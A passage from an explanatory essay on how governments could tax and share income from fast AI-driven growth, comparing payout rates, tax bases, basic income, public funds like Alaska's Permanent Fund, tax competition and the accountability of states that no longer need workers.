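An economy that paid out 10% would double about nine times in twelve years, and at roughly that point Binder's solar film would run out of land. Its payments would overtake those of an economy paying out 20% just as growth had to slow. The economy paying out 20% would reach the same size about a year and a half later, and from then on it would pay twice as much. The argument for keeping payments low so that everyone gains later is therefore weak for shares of 10–20%, though it has some force against paying out 40% from the start.

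The fixed share that gives the largest payment in year T is 1/(λT), which is about a third when T is five and a sixth when T is ten.

### Choosing what to tax

Some taxes discourage investment much less than others. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect AI to erode wage taxes first and suggest relying mainly on consumption taxes at that stage. Their article *The future of tax policy* adds that governments should distinguish services for final users from productive capital. A government could tax an AI tutor, for example, but not an AI that designs machine tools.

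In an industrial explosion, a consumption tax would collect very little from owners who reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, when AI systems themselves absorb a growing share of resources and human consumption becomes too small to tax. They treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. The best tax rate then depends on how heavily people discount the future.

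Land looks like a better target, since taxing it can't reduce its supply. A summary of Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* gives unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets as examples of things governments could tax heavily without taxing the normal return on capital. If an economy covered the ground with solar panels, rents on sunny land could become enormous.

Taxing AI services directly, such as by charging for each token (a piece of text that a model processes), would probably raise less than people hope. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that such a tax eventually becomes irrelevant, because scarce hardware or human work limits output and AI software's share of income tends to zero. Data centres also make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix, so a tax on computing alone would miss most of the economy,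 including steelworks and machine factories.

### Cash, services, shares and public funds

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the ways a government could distribute the money it raises, leaving aside how much it raises. They argue that these ways differ mainly in how much control they give people over the capital that produces their income.

| Route | What people receive | Who controls the capital | What happens if a company moves abroad |
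|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | Private owners, within the law | The government may lose the tax |
| Basic services | Free housing, food, care and other services | Private owners, within the law | The government may lose the tax |
| Public fund | Cash or services paid for by dividends | The government, as a shareholder | The fund keeps its dividends |
| Basic capital | Shares that pay dividends | Citizens, as shareholders | Citizens keep their dividends |

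Cash is the simplest option, and people can use it to buy whatever they want, including shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might hand out capital instead. Some people would save too little or invest badly. Widely spread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. A large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small shareholders can, and some private companies accept only large investors.

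If rents or care costs rise, people who get free services still receive as much as before, but the government has to pay more. Governments could also hand out computing time, which people could use or rent out. A fixed number of hours on today's chips would soon be worth very little, so the allowance would have to be a share of total computing capacity.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares taxing capital income to fund a basic income with giving everyone part of the capital, and finds that both can produce the same distribution of after-tax income. But the basic income has to rise in line with total capital income, so politicians must keep raising it, while a shareholder's claim grows automatically.

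Ownership also makes it easier to postpone payments without losing them. If a government takes a tax in newly issued shares instead of cash, the company keeps its money and builds more factories, while the public owns a fixed part of everything they later produce. A government that postpones a cash tax can only hope to collect it later. This is a strong reason to prefer public ownership if growth is fast, provided that people have something else to live on in the meantime.

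Shares protect people only if they keep them. Someone who needs money in the first hard years might sell shares that would have been worth hundreds of times as much a decade later. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling shares and similar limits on borrowing against a future basic income.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's Permanent Fund, which the state built from oil revenue, is the best-known public fund that pays cash to everyone. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund was worth $91.9 billion after returning 12.42% in its latest financial year. The $3.8 billion it sent to the state was about two-thirds of the revenue the state could spend freely.

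Little of that reaches residents as cash. According to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), the 2026 dividend is $1,000, with another $200 to help with energy bills. The payments cost about $720 million in total, less than a fifth of what the fund sent to the state. Each recipient gets $1,200, slightly less than the extreme poverty line of about $1,300 a year.

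The legislature sets the amount of the dividend each year, weighing it against the state's other spending. Keithley objects that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. Alaska's experience is good evidence that a public fund can last for decades, but also that owning the fund doesn't guarantee people an income from it.

At today's returns, a fund of this kind would need about $130 trillion to pay every American the poverty-line income of $15,960, assuming it paid out about 4.1% of its value, as Alaska's did. That is more than two and a half times the value of all American buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. If automation raised the return on capital to 59% a year and the fund paid out half of that return, about $18 trillion would be enough. Governments would do best to buy shares before other investors expected such returns, since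 prices would rise once they did.

Norway invests its oil revenue in a fund that helps pay for public services. Singapore can spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves, so Nayebi warns that its 17% corporate tax rate understates what the public collects. Fast Company Middle East reports that Gulf governments already own large stakes in AI through companies such as Humain, G42 and MGX. These governments could share AI profits without a tax, although none of the stakes yet pays citizens a guaranteed income.

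### Capital that moves to low-tax places

Companies can already avoid tax by reporting their profits in another country. AI makes this easier because a model can serve customers anywhere, and its owner can choose which subsidiary holds the rights to it. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* describes a squeeze in which governments lose taxes on wages and fail to collect enough from companies, while more people need support.

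Factories and power stations are harder to move, but fast growth would weaken that protection. In an economy that doubled every 18 months, at least half of all machines would be less than 18 months old. A country that raised its taxes would keep its existing factories, but within a few years most of the world's factories could be somewhere else. Rivalry between countries would add to the pressure. If two countries started with economies of equal size, one that paid out 10% of its net output would be 1.8 times as large after ten years as one that paid out 20%.

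Governments can tax land, ore and sunlight without driving them away, because they can't move. They can also tax consumption based on where the customer is. Nayebi also points to withholding taxes, which a country collects on payments before they go abroad, and to international agreements on minimum tax rates. Public funds and individual shareholders can own companies in any country. These measures could probably sustain a capture rate of 10–20%, but 50% would be much harder to sustain unless the main industrial countries cooperated.

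Countries without AI companies or much industry are in the weakest position. They can tax payments for AI services, but they have few factories whose profits they could tax. Windfall Trust proposes a global dividend system for this reason, but nobody has shown how to make the richest countries pay for one.

### States that no longer need workers

All these routes assume a government that wants to share this income. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Owners would have little to fear from strikes, and a government with automated weapons would not have to worry about soldiers siding with the public.

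Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour the economy doesn't need, especially the elderly. Such transfers can also last without workers' support if rich people punish one another for not paying. Each pays taxes that fund the courts, which make the others pay.

The elderly are only a partly reassuring example, because they vote in large numbers, most of them paid taxes for decades, and today's workers expect to receive pensions themselves. These conditions developed in countries that depended on workers. Norway is a better example, because its government receives a great deal of oil money and still spends generously on its people. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its record mostly supports the view that good institutions can survive such wealth, and gives little reason to expect them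 to develop after the wealth arrives.

Trammell and Ho also discuss a more extreme safeguard, in which each citizen owns some real machines and can switch them off. This would replace workers' current power to strike. But it would also let a hacker or an angry minority shut down power stations, and a government with automated police could confiscate the switches. Ordinary share ownership has a milder form of the same weakness, since it depends on the government obeying the courts.

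Timing probably matters more than the choice between cash and shares. While companies still need workers and governments still need their taxes, people have some means of enforcing a demand for a share of the capital. After full automation, they would have to rely on rights they already held.
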